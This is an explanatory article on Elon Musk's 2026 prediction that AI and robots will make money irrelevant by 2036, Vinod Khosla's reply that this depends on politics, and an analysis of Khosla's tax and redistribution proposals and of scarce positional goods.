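# Vinod Khosla's warning about Elon Musk's prediction that money won't matter in 2036

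## What Musk predicted and how Khosla replied

In July 2026 Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket and artificial intelligence (AI) company SpaceX, predicted that AI and robots would make goods and services so plentiful within ten years that money would stop mattering. A few days later Vinod Khosla, a Silicon Valley venture capitalist and an early investor in the AI company OpenAI, replied on the social network X that this would happen "only if the politics permits this great abundance". Abundance here means producing enough goods and services for people to meet their ordinary wants at little cost.

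The exchange is only a few sentences long, but it combines three questions: whether abundance will come by 2036, whether it would make money unimportant, and whether most people would get a share of it. Someone might expect robots to bring abundance by 2036 and still think that people will need money to get a house by the sea, or that nearly all the gains will go to whoever owns the robots.

### The interview

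Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of The Economist, interviewed Musk for 90 minutes at Tesla's factory in Texas, and the magazine released the film on 23 July. It was his first long interview since SpaceX's shares began trading in June, according to The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*. His exact wording is not always certain. The machine-generated transcript of The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* has him naming a "massive global pandemic" among the things that could spoil his forecast, but a cleaner transcript of a ten-minute clip, The Economist's *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), has "thermonuclear war" instead. The central lines about money are reliable, because Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Melts Down Over Perfectly Normal Questions in Wild New Interview* quotes them in almost the same form.

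The year 2036 came from Minton Beddoes's opening question. She asked Musk what the world would be like in ten years if he succeeded, and he replied, "10 years, so we're talking 2036." He guessed that AI would exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years and that, barring a world war, the most likely outcome was an age in which "anyone can have anything they can think of".

She then asked how his companies would make money. Musk said that AI is still mostly confined to computers, and that humanoid robots would let it do physical work. Since an economy is just the production of goods and services, he argued, "vast numbers of robots with vast amounts of digital intelligence" would amount to a "quasi-infinite economy". When she asked whether he planned to sell the robots, he instead offered "another prediction": "Money won't matter in 2036."

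Minton Beddoes doubted that the people who had bought Musk's shares thought so. Musk argued that people want money only for what it buys, and he listed food, housing, transport and entertainment. If machines supply more of these than anyone could consume, he asked, what is the money for? When she started to object that he was the one making the robots, he conceded, "I guess between now and then you'll need money, sure." Only the machine transcript has that line, and he said it in passing, but it leaves ten years in which people may lose their wages and still have bills. Minton Beddoes returned to that period after a long stretch on AI safety and China, with questions about jobs, tax and shares. First she asked again whether he would sell robots or keep them and sell what they made. He didn't say who would be paid, and replied that it would be vanity to imagine himself controlling an AI far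 cleverer than he was.

Musk said people without jobs would live on a "universal high income", his term for payments to everyone that would support a high standard of living. The better-known proposal, universal basic income (UBI), is a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone that covers only basic needs.

Minton Beddoes suggested to Musk that, with voters so worried, he might be heading for a revolution. He granted that it would be "a bumpy road". He said that "computer" was once a job title, and that skyscrapers full of clerks used to calculate the interest on bank balances, a job hardly anyone would want back. This time, he said, the change would come much faster. He recommended Iain M. Banks's Culture novels as a picture of where it would lead. They are set in a post-scarcity society, where most goods are too plentiful to need rationing by price or work. Minton Beddoes, who was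 reading one, said she did not find that future very appealing because the humans in it have so little say. She added that Banks was a socialist, which Musk was not sure he agreed with.

She then asked whether people like him would have to pay much more tax, and whether higher taxes on capital should fund some kind of universal income. (Capital means assets that produce income, here chiefly AI systems, chips, data centres, robots and company shares.) Musk thought the Treasury should just "issue people cheques". She said cheques with no revenue behind them would cause inflation. He answered that inflation is only the ratio of money to goods. If output rose by 1,000%, he said, the government could create new money in its database, and prices would fall as long as the money supply grew more slowly than output. He expected the real problem to be deflation, a sustained fall in the general level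 of prices.

Minton Beddoes said she was willing to believe that, but returned to the politics, sketching a future in which frightened voters elect a far-left government that nationalises the companies and ruins the economy with taxes. Musk said that he could swing from exhilaration to terror about AI within a day and that he was not a blind optimist. Asked what governments should do, he talked about AI companies checking one another's models. Asked whether he should pay more tax to fund transfers, he said he had already set the record for tax paid by one person. He expected to pay "many trillions in tax" and was fine with that, but said taxation would become somewhat irrelevant anyway.

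Finally, she tried asking about shares. Musk said he had taken SpaceX public partly so that the public could own some of it. She asked whether he could imagine something like Alaska's public wealth fund, with some of his own equity going to ordinary Americans. He replied that his stock options are taxed at about 45% now and will be taxed at about the same rate again when he dies, which he reckoned leaves a quarter.

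In its own write-up, The Economist says Musk suggested that large-scale redistribution may be necessary, which is generous to him. In the exchange about tax, it was Minton Beddoes who used the word "redistribution". Musk proposed newly created money, which by his account would not require anybody to give anything up. A tax on capital large enough to pay everyone an income would require people like him to give something up.

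### Earlier and later versions of the claim

Musk had been making similar predictions for months, usually without naming a year. According to *马斯克预言到2036年金钱将不再重要* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, he said at Tesla's 2025 shareholder meeting that money might not exist in a future society, or that people might measure it in watts. He joked that shareholders might still want to keep their Tesla stock.

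Late in 2025, Musk told the podcast People by WTF that "money disappears as a concept". Royle (2025) reported his argument in *Bad luck, six-figure earners*. It differed a little from the one he gave in July. On the podcast, Musk described money as "a database for labor allocation", roughly a record of who has worked and who may therefore call on the work of others. He argued that nobody would need this record once machines did everything. He set no date for that, though he thought work would become optional in less than 20 years, and perhaps in as little as 10 or 15. Royle also asked who would get the larger home in the better location if there were no money. Neither version of Musk's argument answers this, since more robots would not create more good locations.

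The deflation argument appeared in June 2026, in a clip that the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis posted the day before SpaceX's shares began trading. Musk said that output would outpace the supply of money and that money would "stop being relevant at some point in the future". Diamandis pointed out that this would happen just as Musk was becoming a multi-trillionaire. "Yeah, pretty much," Musk replied (Rogelberg, 2026, *Despite his new trillionaire status, Elon Musk says money ‘will stop being*).

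After July, Musk became vaguer. In an interview that the Chinese state broadcaster China Media Group released in late September, he said it was "not clear to me that money will even matter in the future" and that robots would build you a castle if you wanted one. Fore (2026) observed in *Elon Musk says money might ‘not even matter’ in the future* that Musk had kept pushing back the date of his predicted age of abundance.

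Musk had also recorded an interview in early August with his biographer, Walter Isaacson, for the podcast The Builders, which came out on 20 October. According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *ИИ без гроша в кармане* (2026), Musk said he doubted that money would keep its value over the generations, and he repeated his advice not to bother saving for a retirement 10 or 20 years away. In Huxiu's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), an edited Chinese version of the conversation, he makes a prediction similar to his earlier one about watts, that ordinary currencies will stop working and people will measure value in power, mass and energy.

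In the Huxiu version, Musk also reckoned that AI confined to text could raise world output by only 20% to 30%, or about $30 trillion. That is far short of a quasi-infinite economy, which he thought would depend on very large numbers of humanoid robots doing physical work. Allen (2026), in *Musk tells Isaacson "AI and robots" will need to fix deficit*, reported that Musk also told Isaacson that AI and robots would have to fix the US government's deficit. Since a deficit is a money problem, he evidently expects money to matter for some time.

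Of these statements, only the one to Minton Beddoes ties the end of money to 2036. It is the boldest form of the claim and the one Khosla answered.

### Mockery and a dare

Much of the ridicule that followed had little to do with money. Gizmodo criticized the whole interview and spent most of its article on Musk's cuts to foreign aid, his views on Europe and immigration, and his temper. Its main complaint about the money claim was that he had made it before to podcasters who never asked how it would work, and it credited Minton Beddoes with asking. It also disputed Musk's view that shop tomatoes are better than home-grown ones, which he had raised to explain that work would become a hobby, like gardening.

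Lance Ulanoff's TechRadar opinion piece, *Elon Musk's age of abundance is an AI pipe dream*, disputed that abundance would ever arrive. Ulanoff argued that the world's resources and energy are limited, that a seventh of its people live in poverty, and that AI so far consumes a great deal of electricity and water. These objections leave open what would happen to money if abundance did arrive.

On 27 July, the Nobel laureate economist Daron Acemoglu asked Musk on X why, if money won't matter in 2036, he didn't pledge to give away his fortune of about $1 trillion by then. Acemoglu called this a chance "to put your money where your mouth is" (Fortune China, 2026) and added that an impartial body should approve the charities, according to Gizmodo. Musk replied that he was "actually going to do something along these lines", according to *A Nobel economist challenged Elon Musk to donate his entire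 $1T fortune* (Lake, 2026), published the same day.

Musk usually answers questions about his wealth by saying that it consists of shares, which he holds to control his companies. The pledge is still a good test, because he also told Minton Beddoes that control would stop mattering once AI was in charge, and that humans were unlikely to be in charge in ten years. By his own reasoning, a pledge due in 2036 would require him to give up almost nothing of value. In October he promised one SpaceX share to every child in the United States, to be handed over in 2027. Kommersant valued the gift at more than $10 billion and his fortune at $920 billion, so the gift is about 1% of his wealth. He also said that the part of his fortune he leaves in his will should go to his charitable foundation, but that plan has no date.

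### What each man owns

Both men stand to gain if people believe that abundance is coming. SpaceX now includes Musk's AI company, which makes the chatbot Grok, and Musk holds more than 80% of SpaceX's votes. Its stock market value reached $2.6 trillion within days of the listing but had dropped to $1.6 trillion by the time of the interview. Minton Beddoes remarked that, according to the prospectus, nearly all of SpaceX's future revenue would come from AI. Rogelberg reports that Musk wants the humanoid robot Optimus to account for 80% of Tesla's value, and that its production has been delayed several times. Musk's Tesla pay package is worth up to $1 trillion, and one of its goals is the delivery of a million robots.

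Musk's wealth passed $1.1 trillion on the day of the SpaceX listing. *诺奖得主挑战马斯克* (孙, 2026) cites a Bloomberg estimate that it had fallen to $709 billion by the day of Acemoglu's dare, so Acemoglu's round figure of $1 trillion was already out of date. The forecast that robots will do nearly all work is the main reason to pay a high price for the shares. Musk has therefore made a lot of money from the forecast, though that doesn't make it wrong.

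Khosla co-founded the computer company Sun Microsystems in 1982 and now runs the investment firm Khosla Ventures. In 2019 he bought 5% of OpenAI for $50 million, valuing the company at $1 billion, according to Entrepreneur India's *Vinod Khosla’s AI Vision* (2025). Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later fell out with it, told Minton Beddoes that it had become an $800 billion company. Fortune reports that Khosla invested after Musk failed to provide funding he had offered. The two have also quarrelled in public, in harsher terms than the July 2026 post. In August 2024, Khosla called Musk's remarks on climate change "soooo dumb", and Musk asked whether Khosla had even listened to them, Fortune (2024) reported.

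They live off capital, while most people live off wages. Economists call the part of national income that goes to workers the labour share; the rest goes to the owners of capital. Fortune (2026) quoted Khosla as saying in March 2026 that labour makes up $15 trillion of US output and "will mostly go away". If he is right and nothing else changes, the labour share will collapse and people with holdings like Khosla's and Musk's will receive most of what the economy produces.

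### Khosla's post, his essay and Fortune's reading

News reports about Khosla's reply tend to mix his post with his essay and a journalist's interpretation. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked*, quotes the very short post, in which Khosla wants to "modify" Musk's prediction to say that money won't matter in 2036 "only if the politics permits this great abundance". Khosla also linked to his essay. In the quoted words, he doesn't mention elites, inequality or dystopia, and he doesn't dispute the date.

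Khosla's qualifier can mean two things. Politics might prevent the abundance, or it might let the machines produce it but fail to share it out. Khosla does worry about the first. In March 2026 he said that "the single biggest danger to AI adoption is politics", and gave as his example a New York bill to ban AI from giving medical or legal advice (Fortune, 2026). Laws of that kind would also hurt his investments. Taken literally, his sentence fits the first meaning better, since what politics "permits" in it is the abundance, but the link suggests the second.

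The link goes to *AI: Dystopia or Utopia?*, a long essay by Khosla from September 2024, almost two years before Musk named 2036. Khosla does warn in it that AI might lead to a society in which "a small elite thrives while the rest face economic instability". But the warning comes in a section that sets out the pessimists' fears in order to answer them, and he calls those fears "mostly unfounded". In the sentence after this warning, he says that redistribution, minimum living standards and legislation can prevent such an outcome. He also writes that capitalism and tax structures exist "by permission of democracy", which is probably the best clue to what he meant by "permits" in July. He says he wrote the essay partly to dispel the dystopian vision of AI.

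The word "dystopia" reached the news through Fortune's headline of 27 July, which described Khosla as warning that Musk's future "could become a dystopia instead". In the article, Lichtenberg interpreted Khosla as arguing that producing abundance and sharing it fairly are separate problems, and that solving the first does not guarantee solving the second. This is a fair reading of the essay, and Lichtenberg also quotes Khosla's line that the outcome depends on the policies of elected officials, but it goes well beyond what Khosla wrote in the post. The article also departs from the essay in places. For example, Lichtenberg describes Khosla as saying that AI substitutes for human brainpower, but Khosla wrote in the essay that AI "amplifies and multiplies the human brain".

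The people who replied to Khosla on X mostly disputed Musk's prediction rather than Khosla's warning. One called the premise "beyond ridiculous", arguing that police officers, firefighters, doctors and nurses will not work for free. Another said that Musk is often right in the end but 10 to 15 years early.

CFi.CN's *马斯克说十年后钱将不再重要，硅谷风投大佬回应* (2026), a Chinese retelling published a day after Fortune's article, mistakenly placed Khosla's warning about the small elite in the post itself. He had written that warning in 2024, directly before explaining how a democracy could keep it from coming true.

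## Khosla's argument and his tax plan

The essay Khosla linked to is about 13,000 words long, and much of it describes what AI could provide, from a tutor for every child and cheap fusion power to songs like the one he made with AI for his daughter's wedding. The argument about money takes up a small part. Khosla thinks AI will make work so cheap that most people will no longer be able to earn a living from their labor, and that a democracy can choose to use the gains to support them. In June 2026, a month before his exchange with Musk, he published a plan in the Financial Times for raising some of the money.

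### From cheap expertise to lost wages

Khosla begins by comparing AI to the steam engine. Engines multiplied human muscle, he writes, and AI will do the same for the brain. At first, people stay in charge and get more done. In his shorter summary of the essay, Khosla expects them to spend five to ten years overseeing AI "interns" that double or triple their productivity. Later, he argues, AI will take over whole jobs, probably within 10 to 25 years, and retraining will stop helping because the machines may surpass people at the new jobs too. So Lichtenberg had some basis for reporting that Khosla sees AI as a substitute for brainpower.

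Khosla's best-known estimate is that AI can do 80% of the work in 80% of jobs, which is 64% of all work if all jobs are the same size. This explains an odd remark from March 2026 about "80% of all jobs, so two-thirds of all jobs", quoted by Lichtenberg (2026) in *OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla believes AI will be able to do 80%*. Headlines tend to report only the 80%. The remaining fifth of a job matters because an employer whose staff have lost 80% of their tasks might keep one person in five, or keep everyone and sell five times as much.

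Which of these happens depends on how much more people want when the price falls, and Khosla gives two different answers for doctors. He estimates that a million American doctors earning $300,000 each cost $300 billion a year. In the full essay, he thinks this spending will probably stay the same and buy ten times as many services. In the summary, he calls it "Unlikely" that a 90% price cut would make people consume ten times as much medicine, because nobody breaks more bones when orthopaedic care gets cheaper. The summary is more convincing. If patients used three times as much care at a tenth of the price, they would spend $90 billion and save $210 billion. Patients would benefit greatly, but most doctors would lose their salaries.

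Khosla imagines the same thing happening in housing, energy, food and transport, until machines provide them at almost no cost and nobody works in those industries. He expects labour to lose value relative to capital, and even more relative to ideas and machine-learning technology. He also rejects the usual argument that new technology creates more jobs than it destroys. He compares the change with the decline of farming, which he says employed most Americans in 1900 and 4% of them by 1970. (The share in 1900 was nearer 40%, but the fall was still large.) That decline took three generations, and he expects this change to be much faster.

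If machines do the work, the income goes to whoever owns the machines, unless competition passes it on to customers as lower prices. Khosla allows that a small elite could end up with most of it "in a democracy that drifts without strong policy". He thinks average incomes may rise while median incomes fall, which can only happen if the gains at the top outweigh the losses in the middle. (He adds that the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, would fall too. A lower Gini means more equality, and in his next sentence he has the disparity widening, so this is presumably a slip.)

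Khosla proposes redistribution, perhaps through UBI, and is confident that voters can bring it about because a democracy sets the rules of capitalism. He points out that the law already affects the relative cost of labour and capital, for instance through the tax on capital gains, the profit from selling shares or other assets. In his view, the market was never neutral, so redistribution would replace one set of political choices with another. He also expects governments to have the money. If annual economic growth rose from 2% to 5%, he writes, they could build up "transition funds" like the ones oil has paid for in Norway.

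But voters can have the power to redistribute and not use it, as one of Khosla's own examples suggests. He compares AI with the cheap Chinese goods of the past few decades, which lowered American prices but put factory workers out of work. (He puts the losses at tens of millions of jobs, which can't be right, because American manufacturing never employed as many as 20 million people.) The United States was a democracy throughout, but Khosla complains that hardly any policy helped those workers. He thinks AI will be different because consumers' spending power will rise along with output. For people who have lost their wages, that increase depends on the redistribution he is arguing for.

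Khosla is also relaxed about who will own the machines. He argues that no single company is likely to dominate AI, because cloud services and no-code tools let small teams build things with it. That shows many people will be able to use AI, but using it doesn't give them a share of the profits. He adds that no technology chief executive is likely to hold close to a controlling interest in his company, though Musk's hold on SpaceX is an obvious exception.

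### What politics might refuse

Khosla's July condition could mean that politics might block the abundance or that politics might fail to share it, and in the essay he worries about both.

Among the obstacles to AI, Khosla lists in his essay established organizations that defend their position (his example is the actors' union), politicians who exploit public fear, "modern-day Luddites", and journalists who give a few AI failures too much attention. He also notes that a society may not allow AI to do a job even when AI is capable of it. By March 2026 he was also citing the New York bill on medical and legal advice and a German labour law that keeps robots from working in shops on Sundays. Munis (2026), in *Billionaire OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla thinks 80% of jobs could vanish*, added that New York legislators were considering a moratorium on permits for new data centres.

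In a slide deck from May 2025, Khosla wrote that populists "can slow but not stop this". If he is right, such laws would not prevent abundance in the long run, but Musk would still be wrong about 2036 if politics delayed the robots by ten years.

In the economic part of the essay, Khosla says that disparity beyond a certain point will cause social unrest and that capitalism should now aim to reduce inequality as much as to increase efficiency. He describes a future in which people paint, explore and garden because they no longer need jobs, then writes that "the real question is whether or not everyone will be able to participate". He also wrote "AI makes post-scarcity possible; policy makes it fair" on a slide from 2025.

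Lichtenberg read the July post as a warning about sharing. In support, he quoted Khosla as writing that the outcome depends on officials' willingness to tackle "the severe redistribution problem pure capitalism may create". Those words are not in the essay on Khosla's website, where Khosla writes only that much "will depend upon the policy approach our elected officials take". Khosla may have used the stronger wording elsewhere.

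Khosla connected the two worries in the March interview. "You can't leave 80% of the population behind," he said. "They will revoke capitalism if that happens." If he is right, abundance that only the owners enjoy won't last, because the people left out will vote to end the arrangements that produced it. This is probably the best reading of the July post, though he didn't spell it out there. It also makes redistribution look like a sensible way for Khosla to protect his own wealth, which Munis reports as $11.5 billion.

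Khosla called the Trump administration "very good about less regulation and wanting to win" but "very poor about taking care of the people who need taking care of". Such a government might permit the abundance and still leave most people with little of it.

### Why 2036 is early by his own dates

Khosla is an optimist, and he spends much more of the essay attacking pessimists than agreeing with them. He takes the risk of rogue AI seriously but worries much more about losing the technological race to China, which he calls "by far the largest danger that scares me". He therefore opposes aggressive regulation. He also thinks treaties are pointless because nobody can verify how a country uses AI. He does want much more public money for safety research, and he would eventually require off switches. He does not propose slowing AI down to give workers time to adjust. He wants the change to come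 quickly and the government to look after the people it hurts, which leaves legislators little time to work out how to do so.

Even so, he did not expect the transition to be complete by 2036. In the 2024 essay he divided the future into the first 10 years, the next 15 and the 25 after that, and warned that "the 10-25 year transition could be very messy". Counting from 2024, that period would run from 2034 to 2049, so 2036 would be about two years into it. In the summary Khosla says life may not feel dramatically different for five years, the dramatic changes will come after 10 to 20 years, and he can imagine a "consumer utopia in 25+ years".

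Khosla's growth figures also fall well short of Musk's. He calculates that 5% annual growth for 50 years would bring output per person to about $1 million. From 2024 to 2036, that rate would make the economy 80% larger, compared with 27% at the old rate of 2%. That would be a remarkable boom, but far from a "quasi-infinite economy". The 1,000% rise in output that Musk imagined when he defended printing money would take 49 years at 5% a year. Khosla warns, however, that GDP will become a poor measure of living standards once prices collapse, so these figures might understate how well off people would be.

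Khosla has since brought his dates forward a long way. In the summary, he gave AI 25 years to be able to do 80% of the work in 80% of jobs. By May 2025, he was predicting in his slides that this would happen before 2030 for experts such as doctors and engineers, and around 2030 for manual workers. In the essay, he suggested a million humanoid robots after 10 years and a billion after 25. In March 2026, he expected the billion within a decade, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla predicts today’s 5-year-olds won’t ever need to get*. His robot forecast for the mid-2030s had grown roughly a thousandfold in about 18 months.

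By 2030, though, Khosla expects AI to be able to do the jobs, but employers may take years to hand them over. His newer forecasts still include a rough period. He told Fortune that 2030 to 2040 would be "really chaotic, and country by country, different". At a Stanford event, he predicted five years of rising productivity and cost cutting, followed by a deflationary decade. Perhaps he did not dispute Musk's date in July because he only wanted to add a point about politics. By his account, 2036 would fall within the chaotic period even with good policy.

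### From essays on doctors to tax reform

Khosla had long held versions of this view. In a talk transcribed by The Singju Post, he recalls writing two blog posts in 2012, "Do We Need Doctors?" and "Do We Need Teachers?", and says it is now clear that doctors will play a minor role in healthcare. He says he predicted both abundance and a widening income gap in a 2014 essay on AI. In another early essay, on reinventing what he calls societal infrastructure, he asked how everyone on earth could live as well as the richest 10%. The 2024 essay combines the ideas of cheap expertise, rising inequality and better living standards worldwide, and it gives more attention to what governments should do.

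Even then he was cautious about policy, warning against "premature action at a national scale" and advising small changes over the next decade while people watched what happened. By March 2026 he wanted to abolish federal income tax for more than 120 million Americans. He expected most of the $15 trillion that labour contributes to US output to disappear, and thought conventional economists had left this deflationary shock out of their forecasts.

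Khosla proposed that from 2030 nobody earning less than $100,000 a year should pay income tax (Gioino, 2026, *Vinod Khosla thinks future presidential candidates should run on removing income tax*). The government would make up the loss by taxing capital gains at the same rates as wages. He wants to end the lower rate on capital gains because he sees it as an incentive for a time when investment was scarce. "We don't have that problem today," he told the Wall Street Journal, in an interview quoted by Capital Brief. TechSpot reported that he tied the change directly to AI in a post on X, writing that labour's portion of the economy "will decline sharply". In *Refounding America*, an article for the technology news site The Information, Khosla argued that major technological revolutions should force people to renegotiate "society's basic economic contract".

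The plan was also meant to win votes. Khosla thinks fear of AI will be the biggest issue of the 2028 presidential election, and City AM's *OpenAI investor calls for tax overhaul as AI reshapes jobs market* quotes him as saying that people mostly fear for their jobs. He told Alyson Shontell, Fortune's editor-in-chief, that the 123 million people who would benefit "will vote for a candidate" who promised the plan. Senator Maria Cantwell, who was on a panel with him in Washington that month, was less sure, saying that Congress is "a little better at the near term". The idea was better received in Silicon Valley. OpenAI published its own proposals for economic reform in April, and Fortune (2026) described Khosla's thinking as a possible consensus among the industry's most powerful people.

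Khosla calls the exchange "tax neutral", meaning that the new tax on capital gains would replace the lost income tax. He later estimated that it would raise about $400 billion a year, or $3,250 for each of the 123 million people exempted from income tax. The exchange can work if they currently pay less than that on average, which seems likely. Gioino estimated that the exemption would cost at most $1 trillion to $1.4 trillion a year. If so, the new tax would raise too little to replace the lost revenue, but the estimate is hard to believe. It comes to between $8,000 and $11,000 per exempted person, when a single person on $60,000 owes only about $5,000. Gioino also cites an estimate from the Tax Policy Center, a think tank, that about 76 million households owe no federal income tax at all.

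Khosla has been imprecise about the threshold, though. If someone earning $100,000 owes nothing and someone earning $101,000 is taxed as usual, a $1,000 raise would cost more than $13,000 in tax. The government could avoid this by exempting the first $100,000 of everyone's income, but then the richest taxpayers would also get the tax cut, and the plan would cost far more.

A more basic problem is that an income tax exemption helps only people who have an income. If AI takes most jobs soon after 2030, as Khosla expects, many of the people he wants to help will have no wages to exempt.

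### The Financial Times plan

The plan Khosla published in June goes further. He would tax capital gains as ordinary income after 2028, raising about $400 billion a year. After 2030 he would add a 20% tax on AI computing and robot labour, which he expects to raise another $150 billion to $200 billion. A levy on AI computing is often called a token tax, after the units of text that language models process. He also proposes a $75 billion rebate for 75 million people, nearly free expert services, and a sovereign wealth fund, for which he had named Norway's oil fund as the model in March. Such a fund is a state-owned investment fund whose returns can pay for public spending or payments to citizens.

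The rebate comes to $1,000 per person. For comparison with the total, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025, according to *34 Ways to Tax AI* (2026) by Asad Ramzanali, who directs AI policy at a Vanderbilt University research centre.

By Khosla's estimates, the two taxes would raise $550 billion to $600 billion a year, or about $1,600 to $1,750 per American if shared equally. If growth or the wealth fund pushed the total to $1 trillion, each person would get about $2,900. The $15 trillion of labour income that he expects to mostly vanish is about $43,500 per American, 15 times that $2,900.

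| Annual amount | Per American | Share of the $15 trillion in labour income |
|---|---|---|
| $550 billion to $600 billion (Khosla's two taxes) | $1,600 to $1,750 | about 4% |
| $1 trillion | $2,900 | 7% |
| $15 trillion | $43,500 | 100% |

This money could help people through a bad few years, but it is far too little to replace wages. If Khosla still wants the income tax exemption, it would use up much or all of the $400 billion from capital gains before anyone received a payment. The wealth fund would not fill the gap soon either. At a 4% return, a fund needs $25 trillion, about 30 times what Musk said OpenAI was worth, to pay out $1 trillion a year.

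Public services would need money too. Ramzanali notes that about three-quarters of federal tax revenue comes from taxes on labour. Total revenue is roughly $5 trillion a year, so taxes on labour raise nearly $4 trillion. If most wages disappeared, Khosla's two taxes would replace only about a seventh of what the government could lose, even if none of the money went to paying people an income.

However, these estimates are for an economy like today's. If the $15 trillion moved from workers to shareholders, the capital gains tax would raise far more than $400 billion. Khosla mostly expects competition to turn the lost wages into lower prices, which would help consumers but leave the government with less profit to tax. The $15 trillion can become profits, lower prices or some of each, but he can't count all of it as both.

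His figures for the AI tax have the same problem. To raise $150 billion to $200 billion at 20%, the government would have to tax $750 billion to $1 trillion of computing and robot labour. That is only 5% to 7% of the labour income he expects to disappear. The estimate may just reflect how early in the transition the tax would start. But if AI labour becomes as cheap as he predicts, a percentage of its price will never raise much.

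### Shares that nobody sells

The $400 billion depends on people selling assets. The US government taxes a capital gain only when the owner sells the asset, so an investor whose shares have risen by $10 billion owes nothing on that gain while she holds them. If she dies holding them, her heirs can sell without paying tax on the rise during her lifetime. Gioino cites a study that estimated American households' gains between 1954 and 2021 at about $116 trillion, of which less than a fifth appeared on tax returns.

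The top rate on long-held assets is now 20%, and the top rate on wages is 37%. If the whole $400 billion is new revenue, the extra 17 percentage points would have to apply to about $2.4 trillion of gains a year. That is possible in a very good year such as 2021, when the same study found that households gained $16.2 trillion. They would have had to realize about 15% of that by selling assets. But a higher rate gives people a reason to hold on to their shares, and the richest have the least need to sell.

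Khosla's plan is meant to deal with concentrated ownership, but taxing gains as income would cost Musk nothing until he sold his shares, which he keeps to control his companies. A wealth tax would apply to those shares, but Khosla opposes the one proposed in California for billionaires. He prefers to reform federal taxes, in part because billionaires can leave a state (Fortune, 2026). He deserves some credit for proposing a tax on people like himself, since venture capitalists make their money from capital gains and do eventually sell, though founders who never sell would pay much less.

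### The case against taxing computing

Daniel Bunn and Alex Muresiano of the Tax Foundation, a think tank that favours low rates and broad tax bases, had criticized this kind of plan a few days before Khosla published his. They argued that taxes on tokens or computing would be "counterproductive" because they penalize people for adopting a new technology. Bunn and Muresiano (2026), in *Sam Altman, Mark Cuban and Elizabeth Warren are wrong*, would rather tax the new wealth through existing taxes on profits, property and share sales. They note that Loudoun County, Virginia, was able to lower residents' taxes in 2025 partly because its data centres pay so much property tax.

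The objection about adoption is weaker if Khosla is right about costs. Suppose a machine does $100 worth of human work for $7. A 20% tax would raise its price to $8.40, and no employer would go back to paying $100. The tax would discourage adoption only where AI is slightly cheaper than a worker. Those uses may well be common in the early 2030s, which is one argument for delaying the tax or starting with a lower rate.

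Bunn and Muresiano also point out that the split of national income between workers and owners has stayed roughly stable through a century of labour-saving machines. They call predictions that this time will be different "pure speculation". Khosla expects the workers' share to collapse, so he and they disagree mainly about the forecast. The country doesn't need a special tax on AI if that share holds up, but if it collapses, existing taxes will be slow to respond because the leading AI companies may not be making profits yet. Ramzanali notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they have no profits.

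They also warn about special funds for workers displaced by AI. The United States has a similar programme for people who lose their jobs to foreign trade, but few eligible workers use it, partly because it is hard to prove that trade caused a particular layoff. Proving that AI caused one would be at least as hard, since struggling companies already blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. This seems right, but it supports broad payments that don't require anyone to prove why they lost a job.

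### How far a dollar would stretch

Khosla argues that the payments can be small because people won't need much money. If doctors, tutors and lawyers cost almost nothing, a household can do without the income that now pays for them. He told Fortune that by 2040 an income of $30,000, and maybe $10,000, would buy much more than $100,000 does today, according to Rogelberg. He includes housing, although robots that build houses cheaply won't make land cheaper.

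On those numbers, prices would fall by at least 70%, and perhaps by more than 90%, in 14 years, or between 8% and 15% a year. In the worst deflation of the last century, between 1929 and 1933, American prices fell by about a quarter in total. Khosla would say the comparison is unfair, because prices fell then when people stopped spending, and this time they would fall because everything had become easy to make. He may be right, but the country has never experienced a fall in prices close to this scale.

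Whether the plan is adequate depends almost entirely on which of his two figures is closer to correct. If prices fall by 70%, a payment of $2,900 will buy what $9,700 buys now, well below the official poverty line of about $16,000 for someone living alone. If they fall by 90%, it will buy what $29,000 buys now, and a family of four could live comfortably on its payments alone. The $1,000 rebate would be worth between $3,300 and $10,000 in today's money.

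Even this calculation overstates what the revenue could buy, because it measures tax revenue at today's prices and spending at 2040 prices. When prices fall by 90%, the dollar value of everything the country produces falls too, unless it produces ten times as much. The government would then collect its 20% on much cheaper computing, and its capital gains tax on shares in companies selling their products for a tenth of the old price.

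## Whether abundance would make money unimportant

Khosla's tax plan depends on prices falling a long way. Musk goes further, arguing that nobody will need money once machines make more than anyone could consume. His argument would hold if machines could make everything people want, but the supply of some things can't be increased, and the machines themselves will need scarce energy and materials.

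### What money does

Economists usually say money has three functions. It is a means of payment, so a baker can accept dollars for bread and use them to pay her landlord, who may not want bread. It is a unit of account, which lets people compare the prices of a haircut and a bicycle. It is also a store of value, so people can earn it now and spend it in old age.

Free bread would leave all three in place. The baker's customers would no longer need dollars for bread, but they would still need them for anything that had a price. The Italian newspaper Il Foglio (2026) admired Musk's prediction but advised readers not to take the year literally. More cautiously than Musk, it suggested that money would lose "part of its function" and that the economic problem would become how to distribute the goods.

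Musk tends to conflate three claims: that money will disappear, that basic goods will cost almost nothing, and that nobody will need to earn a living. Basic goods can become very cheap without making money less important. In 1901 an average American family spent more than 40% of its budget on food, and today it spends about 13%. Families spent the difference on bigger houses, healthcare and university fees, and they still worry about money.

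People can also stop earning without losing interest in money. Most retired people don't earn, and many of them watch their spending more closely than when they worked. Musk's universal high income would be something like a generous pension that starts at birth. If the Treasury sends it out as cheques, as he proposes, people will care a great deal about how large they are.

### Penthouses, power and other scarce things

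According to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk on real economy*, Musk thinks that once labour stops limiting production, scarcity will matter only where people create it artificially, as with unique works of art. He leaves out land, which is naturally scarce.

Musk has also said that "everyone can have a penthouse if they want", according to NDTV's *Elon Musk Envisions A Future Where "Everyone Can Have A Penthouse"*. Robots could perhaps build everyone a large flat with a terrace, which would be a huge improvement on how most people live. But a penthouse is at the top of a tower, and robots couldn't house everyone there. And if more people want to live beside Central Park than there is room for, there has to be some way of choosing among them.

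Economists use the term "positional goods" for things whose value depends on how they compare with what others have, such as a penthouse or a place at the most famous university. *Elon Musk and the Mirage of Post-Scarcity* (Saurel, 2026) lists them among the reasons to doubt the 2036 prediction. Making everyone richer doesn't make these goods easier to get, because the other bidders are richer too.

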